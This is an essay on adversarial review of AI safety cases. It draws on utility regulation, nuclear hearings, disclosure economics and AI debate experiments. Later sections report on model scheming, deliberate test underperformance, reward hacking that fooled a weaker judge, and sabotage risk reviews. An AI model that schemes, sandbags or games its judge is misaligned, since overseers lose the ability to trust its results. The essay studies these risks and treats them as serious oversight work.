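American electricity regulation is a closer match for arrangement A, because a private company submits the evidence and the result affects a large, scattered public. A utility with a local monopoly needs a state commission to approve its prices. In a rate review, the company presents its costs and argues for the profit its shareholders should earn. No household has enough at stake to hire an economist to dispute the company's case.

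Most states therefore have a public consumer advocate, an office that represents households and other consumers in these reviews. As a party to the case, the advocate can normally demand information from the utility, call witnesses and challenge the commission's decision in court. Without an advocate, organisations of large industrial and commercial customers may dominate the representation of consumers, as they did in Ontario, Canada, according to a policy brief from Ivey Business School.

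Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller (2013), in *The impact of consumer advocates on regulatory policy*, measured the effect of these offices using rate reviews of American electric utilities from 1980 to 2007. They looked at the allowed return on equity, the yearly profit the commission permits for each dollar shareholders have invested. After controlling for other differences between states, they found that commissions allowed a return 0.45 percentage points lower in states with an advocate. On $1 billion of shareholders' money, that is $4.5 million a year. For the average utility, they estimated the reduction at $7.9 million, or 3.7% of operating income.

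They also found that utilities went through fewer rate reviews in states with an advocate, possibly because companies held back requests they expected someone to fight. If so, the requests that did reach the commission were probably stronger than average, and the 0.45 points may understate the advocates' influence.

The study is unusually good evidence that an institutional opponent changes what regulators decide. It does not show that the decisions improved, because a commission can also set returns too low, and a company that earns too little may put off useful investment. States that create advocates may also differ from other states in ways the study could not fully control for.

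The advocates also did not bring utility profits down to what critics consider a fair level. Synapse Energy Economics' *Utility Returns on Equity* cites a Berkeley estimate that excessive returns cost American consumers an average of $7 billion a year, and gives utilities' choice of when to file for a review as one reason. AI developers have a similar advantage, since they decide when a model is ready and can submit the evidence when it looks best.

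It also matters whom an advocate represents. Fremeth and colleagues found that in states with an advocate, households paid less relative to other kinds of customer, so part of their gain may have come at the expense of businesses. A legislature that created an opponent for AI submissions would have to specify whom it represented. The people a model might harm and the people who would benefit from using it are both absent, and they may want opposite decisions.

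### Hearings that nobody contests

Since 1957, American law has required a hearing before the government permits construction of a nuclear reactor, even if nobody objects. At that time the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and Congress worried that it was licensing reactors with too little openness.

The law did not say what the hearing should involve. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the regulatory work after Congress split the old agency in 1974, long used it to check its own staff. After the staff had finished reviewing an application, the Commission's members or a licensing board asked whether that review was adequate. They did not repeat the technical work. The public could not take part, as Morgan Lewis' *NRC Introduces Major Overhaul of Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026) explains, and the only participants were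 the applicant and the staff. (Anyone who wanted to fight an application could request a separate, contested hearing.)

At these hearings, more people read the application carefully, but nobody opposed it. These readers could ask hard questions, as the judge in the Apollo case did, but only the applicant and the officials who had reviewed its application were there to answer.

Pressure to drop the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) mandatory hearings built up over many years. In 2007 the NRC removed the rules that listed what the hearings had to decide, according to the Federal Register's *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026). The same year, an NRC task force recommended asking Congress to abolish the hearings. The Breakthrough Institute's *Rethinking Uncontested Mandatory Hearings at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* estimates that each hearing took one or two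 years of staff time for an early site permit, and three or four for a licence to build and operate a reactor. In 2024 the NRC moved to hearings entirely on paper, and Congress passed a law to speed up licensing.

On 8 June 2026 the NRC stopped using the mandatory hearing to check its staff's work. Under the Federal Register's *Policy Statement on Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026), it will instead hold a public meeting about 30 days after it accepts an application for review. The applicant may speak for up to half an hour. Members of the public then have up to three hours for questions and comments, with a limit of five minutes each. In August the NRC (2026) announced the first use of the new process, for an advanced reactor. Exchange Monitor (2026) reports that a bill in Congress would end the hearing requirement.

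The new hearing added public participation but dropped the old hearing's sceptical second reader. Speakers at a meeting held before the staff have done their review cannot criticise its conclusions. Few will be able to challenge a reactor design in five minutes, although they may know things about the site that the staff do not.

The NRC's reasons for the change are sensible for nuclear power. It no longer promotes the industry it regulates, it has nearly 70 years of experience, and 94 commercial reactors are running. It also has a separate expert committee that examines reactor safety. Its policy statement does not mention any mistake that the old hearings caught.

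None of these reasons applies easily to frontier AI. The industry is new, its regulators are inexperienced, and governments often want to promote AI while they police it. The FRONTIER Act would put its AI security office in the Commerce Department, whose main job is to help American business. Cost is also less of an objection, because four person-years of work is a trivial expense for a frontier developer, though a delay of several months would not be trivial.

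### The Commission's merger panels

The European Commission tried a cheaper solution, in which officials argue against their own colleagues. The Commission both investigates large mergers and decides whether to allow them. Within a few months in 2002, an EU court annulled three Commission decisions to block mergers. WilmerHale's *After Three Losses, Super Mario Strikes Back* says the court described a poorly organised process and hasty decisions without enough factual support. The Centre for European Reform's *A credible competition process* says the court found "several obvious errors, omissions and contradictions" in the Commission's economic reasoning in one of the three cases, which concerned the French electrical companies Schneider and Legrand.

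In response, the Commission appointed a chief economist with a staff of about ten and set up what The Lawyer's *Marriage vows* calls a "devil's advocate panel" for every in-depth merger investigation. On each panel, experienced officials from outside the case team review the team's conclusions before the Commission decides.

A panel challenges the case team's reasoning, whichever outcome the team favours. If the team wants to block a merger, the panel looks for weaknesses in the case for blocking it, which helps the companies. An equivalent panel for AI would attack a developer's submission only when officials were inclined to accept it, which is when an attack is most useful. The panel would also protect developers from badly reasoned restrictions.

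The panels work in private, so outsiders cannot easily tell how often they change a case team's mind. The panels did not end the Commission's defeats in court. Petit and Rato, in *The Commission's Non-Contractual Liability in the Field of Merger Control*, list a later defeat, *Impala*, alongside the three from 2002, though a higher court set that ruling aside. They also note that companies usually abandon a merger once the Commission has blocked it, so winning in court may come too late to help them. An internal challenge before the decision could therefore be worth more than a stronger right of appeal after it.

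The best argument for an internal contrarian is its low cost. A regulator already employs people who are cleared to see the evidence and know how to read it. It could assign two of them for a few weeks to argue against a submission, without new legislation or a new agency, and without letting more outsiders see a model's most dangerous capabilities. A permanent office of opponents might have little to do for much of the year if there are only a handful of frontier developers.

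The objection to an internal contrarian is that the people in charge can ignore him. The FBI's leaders went ahead with the application to surveil Carter Page despite a Justice Department lawyer's suspicions about who had hired Steele. An official also has to keep working with the colleagues whose conclusions he attacks, and may want one of them to promote him. The Special Advocates' Support Office was set up to be independent, but it still gave way when other government lawyers wanted Toney's files.

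A regulator could reduce the risk that the contrarian is ignored by requiring him to put his case in writing and the decision-maker to answer it in writing. Both documents would be available to any court or inspector who later reviewed the decision. This would cost very little. The contrarian would still not be independent of the regulator, but an official who knows that an inspector may read his answer has a reason to write a good one. Psychologists have tested whether assigned critics improve decisions, though experiments can only partly settle the question.

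### Where AI evaluators fit

The table applies the four tests to these institutions, to the AI evaluators in the proposed FRONTIER Act, and to those that the EU's Code of Practice normally requires.

| | Duty to argue against the submission? | Access to the evidence? | Independent of the submitter? | Can appeal or force a reasoned answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK special advocates | Yes | Yes, but with little help from client or experts | Partly; the government appoints and pays them, though the excluded party usually chooses | Yes |
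| US consumer advocates | Yes, for consumers | Mostly | Yes | Usually |
| Nuclear hearings before June 2026 | No | Yes | Yes | Not needed; the reviewers could withhold approval |
| Nuclear hearings since June 2026 | No, though speakers may object | Public documents | Mostly | No; staff should answer questions |
| EU merger panels | Partly; they challenge the case team | Yes | Yes, but not of the decision-maker | No |
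| FRONTIER Act evaluators (proposed) | No | Yes, if they know what to ask for | No; the developer chooses and presumably pays | Partly; the developer must respond, but the regulator need not |
| External evaluators under the EU Code | No | To the model | No; the developer chooses | No |

Neither kind of AI evaluator is an opposing party, though both have good access to the models. An evaluator who can test a model with most of its safeguards removed may learn more about it than a consumer advocate learns about a power station.

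Independence would be fairly easy to add. The regulator could choose the evaluator and pay it from a levy on developers.

Adding a duty to oppose is harder, because it conflicts with the evaluator's existing job of giving the regulator an impartial judgement of whether the developer's safeguards are adequate. If the evaluator were also legally required to argue that they were inadequate, the regulator would not know whether a negative report reflected the evaluator's real opinion. A legislature that wanted both would need to give the two jobs to different people. It could let the opponent use the evaluator's findings and question the evaluator about them.

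## Why an opponent might improve the decision

An opponent costs money and takes time, and a regulator might decide just as well without one by distrusting developers. Economists have worked out when distrust is enough. Psychologists and computer scientists have tested how well people and AI models judge a question after hearing one side or both.

### What a withheld finding costs

Suppose 20% of new models are dangerous, and that a test gives an adverse finding for 60% of dangerous models and 5% of safe ones. (These numbers are invented.) Out of 1,000 models, 200 are dangerous and 800 are safe. If developers test them all, they get adverse findings for 120 dangerous models and 40 safe ones.

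If the developers disclose every adverse finding, 840 models reach the regulator without one, and 80 of those are dangerous. The risk for a model with no reported adverse finding is therefore 9.5%, compared with 20% for all 1,000 models. If the developers withhold every adverse finding, all 1,000 models reach the regulator without one, and the risk stays at 20%. A regulator that wrongly assumes full disclosure will still put the risk at 9.5%.

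If an opponent uncovers half of the withheld findings, that exposes 60 dangerous models and 20 safe ones. Of the 920 models that still look clean, 140 are dangerous, so the risk is about 15%. This reduction in risk is a little under half of what honest disclosure would have achieved.

| | Models with no known adverse finding | Dangerous models among them | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers test and disclose everything | 840 | 80 | 9.5% |
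| Developers test and withhold every adverse finding | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |
| An opponent uncovers half of what they withhold | 920 | 140 | 15% |
| Nobody tests | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |

If nobody ran the test, candour doesn't help, because the developer has no result to disclose. An opponent won't find one by searching the developer's files either, but one who can run the test could bring the risk for models that pass down to 9.5%.

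A strict duty to disclose may discourage testing. Of the 160 models with adverse findings, 120 are dangerous, so an adverse finding raises the probability that a model is dangerous to 75%. A developer that expects the regulator to approve its model untested gains little by testing it and risks losing that approval. A duty to make proper inquiries, like the one in English courts, would reduce this problem.

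### Treating silence as bad news

A regulator that is sceptical enough may be able to make developers disclose without an opponent. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, illustrates this with a seller of closed boxes that each hold up to 100 apples. The seller can say nothing or understate the number, but cannot exaggerate, because the buyer will count the apples later. If the seller says "at least six", the buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said so and charged more. By the same reasoning, the buyer should conclude that a box with no label is empty. The seller therefore gains nothing by being vague and states the true number.

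In what economists call unravelling, sellers with the fullest boxes of apples label them first, which makes the unlabelled boxes look worse. Sellers with slightly fewer apples then have a reason to label theirs too, and so on until only the empty boxes have no label.

A regulator could reason in the same way. Suppose every developer has run the test and can prove a clean result by handing over the complete record. If a developer hands over nothing, the regulator can assume the result was adverse and put the risk at 75%, so the developer gains nothing by hiding the result.

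This works only if buyers know that the seller knows how many apples are in the box and can check his statement afterwards, and if disclosing and checking both cost very little. Grossman contrasts a diamond's weight, which is easy to check, with a doctor's boast of being the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is too vague. A regulator could check a developer's statement that its model failed all 40 exercises in a hacking test much more easily than the statement "our model poses no serious danger".

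For AI, the most doubtful condition is that the regulator knows what the developer could have disclosed. Suppose only half of the developers ran the test, and the regulator does not know which half. Developers with clean results hand over their records for 420 models. Of the other 580 models, 500 were never tested and 80 have adverse findings that their developers are hiding. The risk among these 580 is about 28%. Silence still raises the regulator's estimate of the risk, but a developer that hides an adverse finding makes its model's risk appear to be 28% instead of 75%, because the regulator cannot distinguish that developer from those that never ran the test.

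A regulator can partly fix this by prescribing tests, as the EPA does for pesticides, because it then knows that every developer has a result. But it cannot prescribe an experiment it has not thought of, so it would have no reason to notice if a developer did not report a danger found by accident.

An opponent can reduce the need for such guesswork. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) analyses decisions that depend on what self-interested parties choose to reveal. According to Gentzkow and Kamenica's summary of one of its results, when parties can prove what they say, all the information comes out if, whatever the truth is, at least one party wants the decision-maker to know it. A developer wants the regulator to know if its model is safe, and an opponent would want the regulator to know if the model is dangerous. However, the opponent would have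 to know about the danger to reveal it.

A regulator with good investigators of its own may still decide better after hearing two opposing parties. In *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, Shin modelled an arbitrator who is on average as well informed as the two parties, and found that the arbitrator still does better by hearing both of them than by relying on his own inquiries. In *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, Kobayashi and Froeb (2000) found that neither approach is always better. In their model, the parties know more, but each produces only its most favourable evidence, while an ideal neutral investigator looks at the average.

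The average of all the test results can be a much better guide than the midpoint between the two sides' figures. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task 10% of the time in nine tests and 60% of the time in a tenth, unusual one. The developer reports 10% and the opponent reports 60%. A regulator that takes the midpoint will settle on 35%, although the average is 15%. But if the unusual test is the one that resembles what a determined criminal would do, the opponent has reported the figure that matters.

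### One investigator or two advocates

A regulator could also pay one impartial person to look for evidence on both sides. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) explains why it can be cheaper to pay two people, each to look for evidence on one side.

Suppose a regulator will allow a limited release of a new model by default. It would withdraw the model if someone found a hidden danger, and allow a full release if someone found that the safeguards were unusually strong. If both findings turn up, they cancel out and the limited release stands. Each search costs $10,000 in effort and succeeds 30% of the time. The regulator cannot see how hard anyone has searched, so it pays a bonus that depends only on its final decision.

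A single investigator earns the bonus if the decision moves away from the default. He has a 30% chance of earning it if he searches on one side only. If he searches on both sides and reports honestly, his chance rises only to 42%, because sometimes he finds evidence on both sides and it cancels out. The second search adds 12 percentage points, so it is worth $10,000 of effort only if the bonus is at least $83,000. At that bonus, the regulator pays an average of $35,000 for $20,000 of work.

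With two advocates, one earns a bonus if the regulator withdraws the model, and the other earns one if it allows a full release. Each advocate has a 21% chance of earning the bonus if they search and no chance otherwise. A bonus of about $48,000 each is enough to motivate both to search, and the regulator pays $20,000 in total on average.

The single investigator also has a reason to be dishonest. Once he has found a hidden danger, evidence of strong safeguards would cost him his bonus, so he may stop looking for such evidence or withhold it. Officials rarely earn such bonuses, but concern for their reputations can have a similar effect. An official who works hard but produces two findings that cancel out may look as if he has achieved nothing.

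The regulator could pay for evidence rather than decisions. *Partisan Advocates*, an article in the *Bulletin of Economic Research*, extends the theory to such contracts and finds that partisan agents are still cheaper to hire than impartial ones.

But having two advocates may not be worth the expense if both have to do the same groundwork, such as learning how to test an unfamiliar model. Each also has a reason to hide whatever helps the other. An opponent whose own tests suggest that a model is harmless will be reluctant to say so, and may need a duty of disclosure too.

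A developer that wants to release its model is already an advocate and pays its own costs, so the state would have to fund only the opponent. In arrangement B, where the developer supports restricting its own model, the opponent would argue against the restriction.

### Experiments on people

In *Adversary Presentation and Bias in Legal Decisionmaking* (1972), Thibaut, Walker and Lind tested whether hearing two sides makes a judge less prejudiced. They led some participants to expect guilt in an assault case by first showing them similar cases in which the accused had broken the law. The participants then heard the facts from either one neutral presenter or two opposing ones. Their expectations influenced their verdicts less when they heard from two opposing presenters.

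This result is useful because a regulator that has found nothing wrong with a developer's last five models may expect the same of the sixth. However, the experimenters supplied the facts, so they tested whether opponents present evidence in a way that counteracts bias, not whether opponents find more evidence.

*Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (Lind, Thibaut and Walker, 1973), by the same researchers, examined the search for evidence. Students played lawyers who could acquire facts about a case, and the researchers controlled how many of the facts favoured each side. Students who represented one party and saw the early evidence go against it searched harder than students in a neutral role. A regulator would want an opponent to be just as persistent when a safety submission looks strong. Their persistence also meant, however, that the judge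 heard a more evenly balanced set of facts than the case contained, so a persistent opponent might make a safe model look doubtful.

An experiment by Block, Parker and two colleagues, published in 2000, bears more directly on hidden test results. They compared hearings in which the judge asked the questions with hearings in which the parties did, and varied how much each party knew about a damaging fact. The parties' questions were better at exposing the fact when the party it would help had a hint of it, but the judge's questions worked better when that party knew nothing. An opponent who sees only the developer's submission may have no hint of an alarming experiment, in which case a regulator with the power to question the developer's staff may do more good than the opponent.

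Critics who are told to disagree may also be less useful than sincere ones. *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared groups in which one member really disagreed with the majority with groups in which a member had been told to disagree. The groups with a sincere dissenter came up with more ideas, and more original ones. People may find it easier to dismiss someone who is only doing a job. A regulator could try to appoint people who already doubt the developer's claims, though it would not always find any. The study measured the quantity and quality of ideas, so it does not show whether sincere dissent helps a group reach the right answer about a dangerous product.

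Someone assigned to oppose may soon come to believe their own side, and become less reliable as a result. In ten experiments with 3,104 people, according to a summary reprinted in a National Affairs digest, merely having an incentive to argue for one side changed what people believed about guilt, character and punishment. The effect appeared even among professional lawyers and among people who could earn money by forming true beliefs. *The Adversarial Bias* (2025), a review article, argues that playing an adversarial role skews how people interpret evidence.

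These findings are another reason to keep the jobs of opponent and evaluator separate. They also cast doubt on the duty of full disclosure, because the engineers who write a safety case may overlook its weaknesses without meaning to hide anything. If paying people to be accurate does not remove the bias, threatening developers with fines may not either.

Most of these experiments used students or other members of the public, who judged short, simple cases in a single sitting. Regulators have technical training and can take weeks to decide. That probably makes them harder to mislead with a clever presentation, but it does not help them with facts they have not seen.

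### Debates between AI models

AI researchers study opposing arguments as a way for people or weaker AI models to supervise models that know more than they do. In a debate, two models argue for different answers to a question, and a judge decides which answer is right. Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer. A consultant that has to argue for a false answer resembles a developer that makes the best case for a dangerous model and has no duty to disclose its weaknesses.

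Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views and half were sceptical of the scientific consensus. The debaters and consultants were copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and had access to relevant sources. The judges' accuracy rose from 63% to 70% across 448 debates and fell from 61% to 60% across 448 consultancies.

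The consultant argued for the wrong answer in about half of the sessions behind the consultancy average. Combined, the results that Rahman and colleagues report separately show that judges ended up right about 84% of the time when the consultant was right, but only about 37% when it was wrong. About half of the judges who started with the correct answer changed their minds after hearing a consultant argue against it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) gives one reason for such mistakes, based on an earlier study: the consultant often obscures the evidence that matters.

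Real developers may be right much more often than these consultants were. In the earlier example, 200 of 1,000 models are dangerous. If every developer argued that its model was safe, a regulator that did as well as these judges did after hearing one side would approve about 125 dangerous models and reject about 130 safe ones. A regulator that heard a debate and was right 70% of the time, whichever side was correct, would approve about 60 dangerous models and reject about 240 safe ones. It would make more mistakes in total, but it would approve about half as many dangerous models, and those are the mistakes that could lead to a catastrophe.

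A regulator's error rates would probably differ from those of volunteers who spent about 11 minutes on each claim, but the same trade-off could arise with better judges. The case for an opponent is strongest when approving a dangerous model is much worse than holding back a safe one.

A more recent experiment found a larger improvement from a lower starting point. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people on unfamiliar scientific and technological subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. They arranged for about half of the participants to start with a false belief about the subject. Debate raised individual judges' accuracy from 41% to 58%, while it was around 50% after consultancy. A coin toss would be right half the time, so some of the improvement may have come from judges becoming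 less attached to a mistaken belief. An accuracy of 58% is also still poor for anyone making an important decision.

Small groups of judges did better. When Carro and colleagues combined the judges' votes and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose from 46% before the debate to 65% after it. Discussion among the judges after the debate brought no clear further benefit. A regulator with a panel of reviewers might therefore do well to record each reviewer's opinion before they meet.

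Debate was less reliable when the judges were AI models. Without planted beliefs, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, but that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that could have been chance. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack. Many of the AI judges had probably learned the facts in training, so debate could add little.

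Like these AI judges, an expert regulator already knows a lot about the general subject. But it does not know what is in the developer's private records. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) points out that many of the successful earlier experiments had debaters argue about a text that the judge could not see, and that the benefit of debate shrank when the judge could read it too. Both debaters had the text in those experiments. An opponent without the developer's records would be like a debater who had not read the text.

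Good debating technique can also mislead. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge AI-written debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as unnecessary jargon, faulty logic or extra length. The tricks moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether that side was right or wrong. The effect may be smaller in ordinary debates, because the researchers kept only tricks that had changed the verdict of at least one AI judge.

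Participants were right 63% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second. The stories themselves could explain the difference, because the study used only four, and the correct side always spoke first in two of them and second in the other two. If speaking order was the cause, that would be worrying for a regulator, which normally reads the developer's submission before any reply. People who said they had focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. A regulator is better placed than these participants to ignore rhetoric and ask for the evidence, if someone can produce it.

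Developers may also get better at persuading a regulator over time. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, studied an AI version of this problem at Google DeepMind. They repeatedly rewarded a model for maths answers that a weaker model judged correct. With no critic, the model learned to fool the judge, and its rewards rose while its accuracy eventually fell. When a critic argued against each answer, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The model's best accuracy was only about two percentage points higher with a critic than without one, but the improvement lasted as training continued.

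The critic needed constraints too. In early trials without a word limit, it learned to write longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge gave too much weight to length. A limit of up to 150 words solved the problem but left the critic less room to explain its objections. Length will not sway human regulators in quite the same way, but an opponent that gets credit for every rejection has a similar incentive to overwhelm them with objections.

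Elasky and colleagues studied when a critic helps a weaker AI judge assess answers to programming and logic problems. In three of the five model combinations they tested, the critic raised a combined score for recognising right and wrong answers by between 7 and 16 percentage points, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. In the other two, it made no clear difference. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first response rather than from further rounds of argument. If the same is true of regulators, one well-informed written critique might be more useful than a long hearing.

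However, this critic was free to agree with the answer, which made it closer to an independent evaluator than to an opposing party. The results therefore do not show that a critic needs a duty to oppose. In a separate check on the programming problems, adding a second model that argued for its own answer did not make up for the lack of a critic. A second opinion on the same answer, from a critic that was good at finding mistakes, did help the judge.

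## What outside reviewers found in developers' safety cases

Outside reviewers have criticised several real AI safety submissions, much as the critics in those experiments criticised a model's answers. One problem they hoped to counter, an old worry in safety engineering, is that people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is.

### The author's bias

After the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006, Charles Haddon-Cave investigated for the British government. His Nimrod Review (2009), as quoted in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), called the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The safety case was full of errors, missed the key dangers, and did almost nothing to make the aircraft safer. According to MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*, the review blamed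 safety cases for a "culture of paper safety", to the detriment of real safety.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, is the best-known critic of the safety case method and wrote *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). One of her main objections is that engineers who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, a form of confirmation bias. She also thinks the bias can spread to the regulator. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, Andrew Rae summarised her view that officials who read a safety case adopt its authors' mindset when they should be adversarial. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research suggesting that it is extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, to write a safety case free of this bias.

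Peter Ladkin, another engineer on the list, asked why the bias had not crippled civil aviation, where engineers who often work for the manufacturer approve technical data on the regulator's behalf. Aviation looks like a weaker counterexample since the 737 MAX crashes. But the failure there was that one group of officials never received an important fact, which is a different problem from reading the evidence too hopefully.

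Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020), in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, defend safety cases more cautiously. They reject some criticisms as resting on false premises, such as the idea that engineers only ever write a safety case after finishing the system, but they accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk. They say evidence on whether safety cases work is scarce partly because companies publish so few of them. They think the useful question is whether safety cases work better than alternatives such as detailed rules.

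*Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014), a contribution to the mailing-list debate, notes that some systems turn out to be acceptably safe even though the argument for their safety had many flaws. Because the developer has to make that argument, a critic who finds a flaw in it has given the regulator a reason to withhold approval, but has not shown that the system is dangerous.

### The proposal for a counter-case

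Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues suggest in *Safety Cases* (2024) that regulators deal with the bias by reviewing a "risk case" alongside each safety case, in effect putting the AI system "on trial". A risk case, or counter-case, is a structured argument by someone other than the developer that the safety case fails or that the system is unsafe.

A counter-case could help most when a developer argues that its model is unable to cause a catastrophe. In Clymer and colleagues' account of these inability arguments, the developer has a red team think of ways that people or the model itself might cause a catastrophe. The red team then designs simpler tasks that anyone following those plans would have to manage, and shows that the model fails at them even after extra training. The argument holds only if the red team is about as inventive as the people who will later use the model. Clymer and colleagues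 think this could be hard to justify, because no red team is likely to think of every strategy. Someone writing a counter-case could look for strategies the red team missed, and would have no stake in finding none.

Buhl and colleagues also see value in outside review. They suggest that outsiders could supply evidence for a safety case, advise the regulator on particular questions, review the whole document or write a risk case against it. But they think developers and regulators should start using safety cases without waiting for outside reviewers, partly because there are not yet enough qualified organisations to do the work.

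This is a reasonable view about when to start, but it doesn't settle how far a regulator should trust a safety case that no outsider has challenged. Buhl and colleagues say a core lesson from other industries is that safety cases need a capable reviewer, and they warn decision-makers not to rely too heavily on safety cases without one.

### Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) wrote counter-cases against a safety case that Google DeepMind had published about its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. DeepMind clarified its main claim before the reviewers began and could comment on a draft near the end, but they otherwise worked from published documents. On Leveson's advice,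 the reviewers tried to show that the model was not safe to deploy.

The safety case is about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developer did not intend. It has two steps:

1. To cause severe harm while DeepMind uses it internally, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities, because it did poorly on tests of them.

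The reviewers found the argument unusually explicit for a public document of its kind and the tests thoughtful, and they praised DeepMind for releasing them.

The reviewers had trouble with the main claim because DeepMind had not defined "severe harm". In a different paper, DeepMind had described severe harm as incidents that "significantly harm humanity" and had left the exact threshold for society to decide. The reviewers had to define it themselves as a single incident that causes more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.

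They also could not tell whether DeepMind meant "internal use" to cover only its own researchers or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, who run products such as Search, Android and Chrome. A model that can change Android's code could do far more damage than one that only helps with research papers. Clymer and colleagues' first two steps in building a safety case are to describe the system and its setting, and then to specify the outcomes it must not cause.

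The reviewers then challenged step 1. DeepMind reasoned that ordinary supervision has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, so a model under similar supervision would need as much skill to do the same. The safety case described its support for this as "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph of analogy.

The reviewers looked for counter-examples and found two disasters in which a single bad change got past the ordinary controls without anyone having to deceive a supervisor. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460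 million.

These examples are imperfect because Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold, and both incidents were accidents, whereas DeepMind was concerned with deliberate harm. But a misaligned model with the same kind of access might only need to disguise one harmful change as an ordinary one, which probably takes much less skill than months of expert deception. The examples therefore weaken step 1, but they do not show that Gemini 2.5 Pro had such access or could have written a change that would pass inspection.

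For step 2, the reviewers asked how much more likely DeepMind's test results would be if its claims were true than if they were false. They concluded that the results gave moderate support to the narrow claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak support to the claim that matters for safety, that the model lacks this ability in actual use. They reached the same conclusions about situational awareness. A model might fail a test but succeed in actual use because it has better tools there or has built up more information. It might also have failed the test on purpose, which DeepMind had not ruled out.

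"Moderate" and "weak" are the reviewers' considered opinions. The reviewers decided against publishing numerical scores because the inputs would have been too subjective.

Finally, the team wrote three counter-cases:

- The test results cannot carry the conclusion. The tests of situational awareness covered a narrow range, the stealth tests overlapped more than their number suggested, and no set of tests on a system whose inner workings nobody understands can be enough by itself when the stakes are high.
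- The argument leans on human supervision without saying what the supervision consists of. A model can work faster than an employee and produce more than people can check, many copies of it can make the same mistake at once, and tired supervisors come to trust it too much.
- A developer cannot justify deployment by testing only the product. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power also examine the organisation that makes the product and how it works.

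All three are arguments that the safety case falls short, and none is an attempt to prove that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous. The third would apply to almost any safety case that relies on test results alone, so a regulator learns little from it about this model. The first two are more useful because a regulator could follow them up by asking DeepMind for evidence that the model performed as well as it could on the tests, and for a description of who checks its work.

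It is also unclear how much DeepMind relied on the document. DeepMind cites the safety case in its published description of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its safety policy describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory. The reviewers could not tell whether the case had informed the decision to release the model or was only research. They judged it by the standard for a release decision. If it was only research, some of their complaints are about things DeepMind was not attempting, and they could not see the real argument for releasing the model, if there was one.

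The review took four person-months, but the six reviewers noticed many of the problems, and saw that the case was incomplete, when they first read the document separately. They spent part of the remaining time reconstructing material that DeepMind may already have had, such as an analysis of how harm might come about. They wrote that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked for what was missing. An opponent with the power to demand documents might therefore finish sooner than this team did.

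### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic let its reviewers see much more. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has reviewed three of the company's arguments about its Claude models. The first two were about sabotage, meaning actions by a misaligned model that contribute to a later catastrophe. The third was about the danger that a model could automate scientific research.

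For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR the full text of the risk report, including passages it removed from the public version. It also shared an internal critique and sample data from its safety tests. METR sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm, such as that nobody had trained the model to hide an ability. METR then asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, to check for misrepresentation. It had interviewed only one before publishing its review.

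For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic again shared the full text and answered more than two dozen questions. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) used some of the same private material and the questions from an internal staff survey.

Each time, METR sent Anthropic its criticisms before publishing, and dropped some of them after Anthropic revised its report or promised to.

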